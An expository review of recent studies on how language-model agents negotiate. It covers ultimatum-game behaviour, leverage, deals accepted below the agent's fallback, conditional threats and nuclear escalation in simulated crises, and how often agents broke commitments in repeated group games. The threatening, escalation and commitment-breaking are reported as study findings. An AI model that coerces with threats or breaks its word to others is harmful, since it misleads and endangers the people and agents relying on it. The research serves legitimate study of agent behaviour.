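Language models learn from human text, so they may copy human bargaining habits. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites several studies in which models, like people, rejected low offers in the ultimatum game. They generally stopped doing so when instructed to act as purely rational maximizers, although the results varied by model and prompt. A model's resistance to unfair demands may therefore depend on a single line of its user's instructions. The article also cites Horton (2023), who asked what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of. A model might reject a low offer because it has read about the ultimatum game, and its refusal would then be weak evidence of how it would act in an unfamiliar dispute.

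In an early test of leverage, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models from the GPT-4.1 generation negotiate a price as buyers and sellers. In six scenarios, one or both sides had either a strong fallback and little time pressure, or a weak fallback and a lot of time pressure. The models largely ignored these differences. Sellers in a weak position still opened at $235,000, the highest price in the range that both sides could accept. Models tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak. Only GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its series, held its position more firmly when it had the advantage.

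These results fit none of the theories, all of which predict that a better fallback helps or at least does no harm. The results come from models that newer ones have since replaced. The experiment changed fallbacks and time pressure together, so it couldn't show how the models would respond to either alone.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) tests the more basic question of whether models refuse deals worse than their fallback. Its agents negotiated repeatedly in groups. The table shows how often they reached a deal and how often they reached an invalid one, in which a party accepted less than its fallback.

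| Model | Deals | Invalid deals |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

Reasoning here means working through the problem in writing before answering. Without it, the two models tested both ways often gave away more than they gained. An opponent could exploit such an agent without a threat, because the agent would accept a deal worse than walking away. With reasoning, Grok made no invalid deals but reached fewer deals overall. DeepSeek avoided nearly all bad deals and still reached agreement most of the time. Most of the models tested are small, fast versions, so their makers' largest models may do better.

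### Language models that threaten

Even if models respond weakly to advantages they already have, they may try to create new ones. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models in charge of rival states in simulated nuclear crises and let them send signals before they acted. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and Claude made 34. The opponent de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's.

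The two models differed more in what they did after making a threat. GPT-5.2 often didn't escalate, and its opponents learned to discount its threats. Claude tended to escalate after giving a warning, so its opponents took its warnings seriously. In one exchange, GPT-5.2 warned that it would "respond with appropriate measures" if Claude used nuclear weapons, but Claude had already reached limited nuclear use, while GPT-5.2 had gone no further than nuclear signalling.

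The opponents judged credibility by asking whether the threatener would act, much as they should under Selten's test and the theory of reputation. They were more discriminating than the 2023 and 2024 models that Oesterheld and colleagues tested, which often gave in even to pointless threats. But Claude's greater credibility hardly made its threats more successful. This comparison is rough, because Claude made only 34 threats and the 29% that succeeded amount to about ten cases. The percentages also don't show how often the opponent would have backed down without a threat. No model lost anything real in a simulated war, so the crises can't show how an agent would treat a threat to something it was actually protecting.

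Whether other agents can rely on a model's commitments also depends on the situation. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measures how often agents broke their commitments in repeated games where every player in a group ran on the same model. The table shows the average rate over ten rounds for four of the games.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each diner to order more | 97% | 27% | 98% |
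| Going to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't crowded | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Using a common resource that everyone can exhaust | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Waiting for someone to volunteer for a costly task | 29% | 62% | 66% |

No model was reliable in all four games. Llama almost always broke its commitments in the restaurant bill game but usually kept them when sharing a common resource. Behaviour also changed as a game went on. When the agents contributed to a fund that benefited everyone, GPT broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the last, while Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%.

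These commitments weren't threats, and nothing forced the agents to keep them. But a rival that had watched an agent keep its word in one kind of game would have little reason to trust it in another. This makes it harder for an agent to profit from a threat or to deter one by announcing that it will refuse. To rely on Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair demands, an agent would have to convince others that it would follow the rule in a dispute they had never seen it face.
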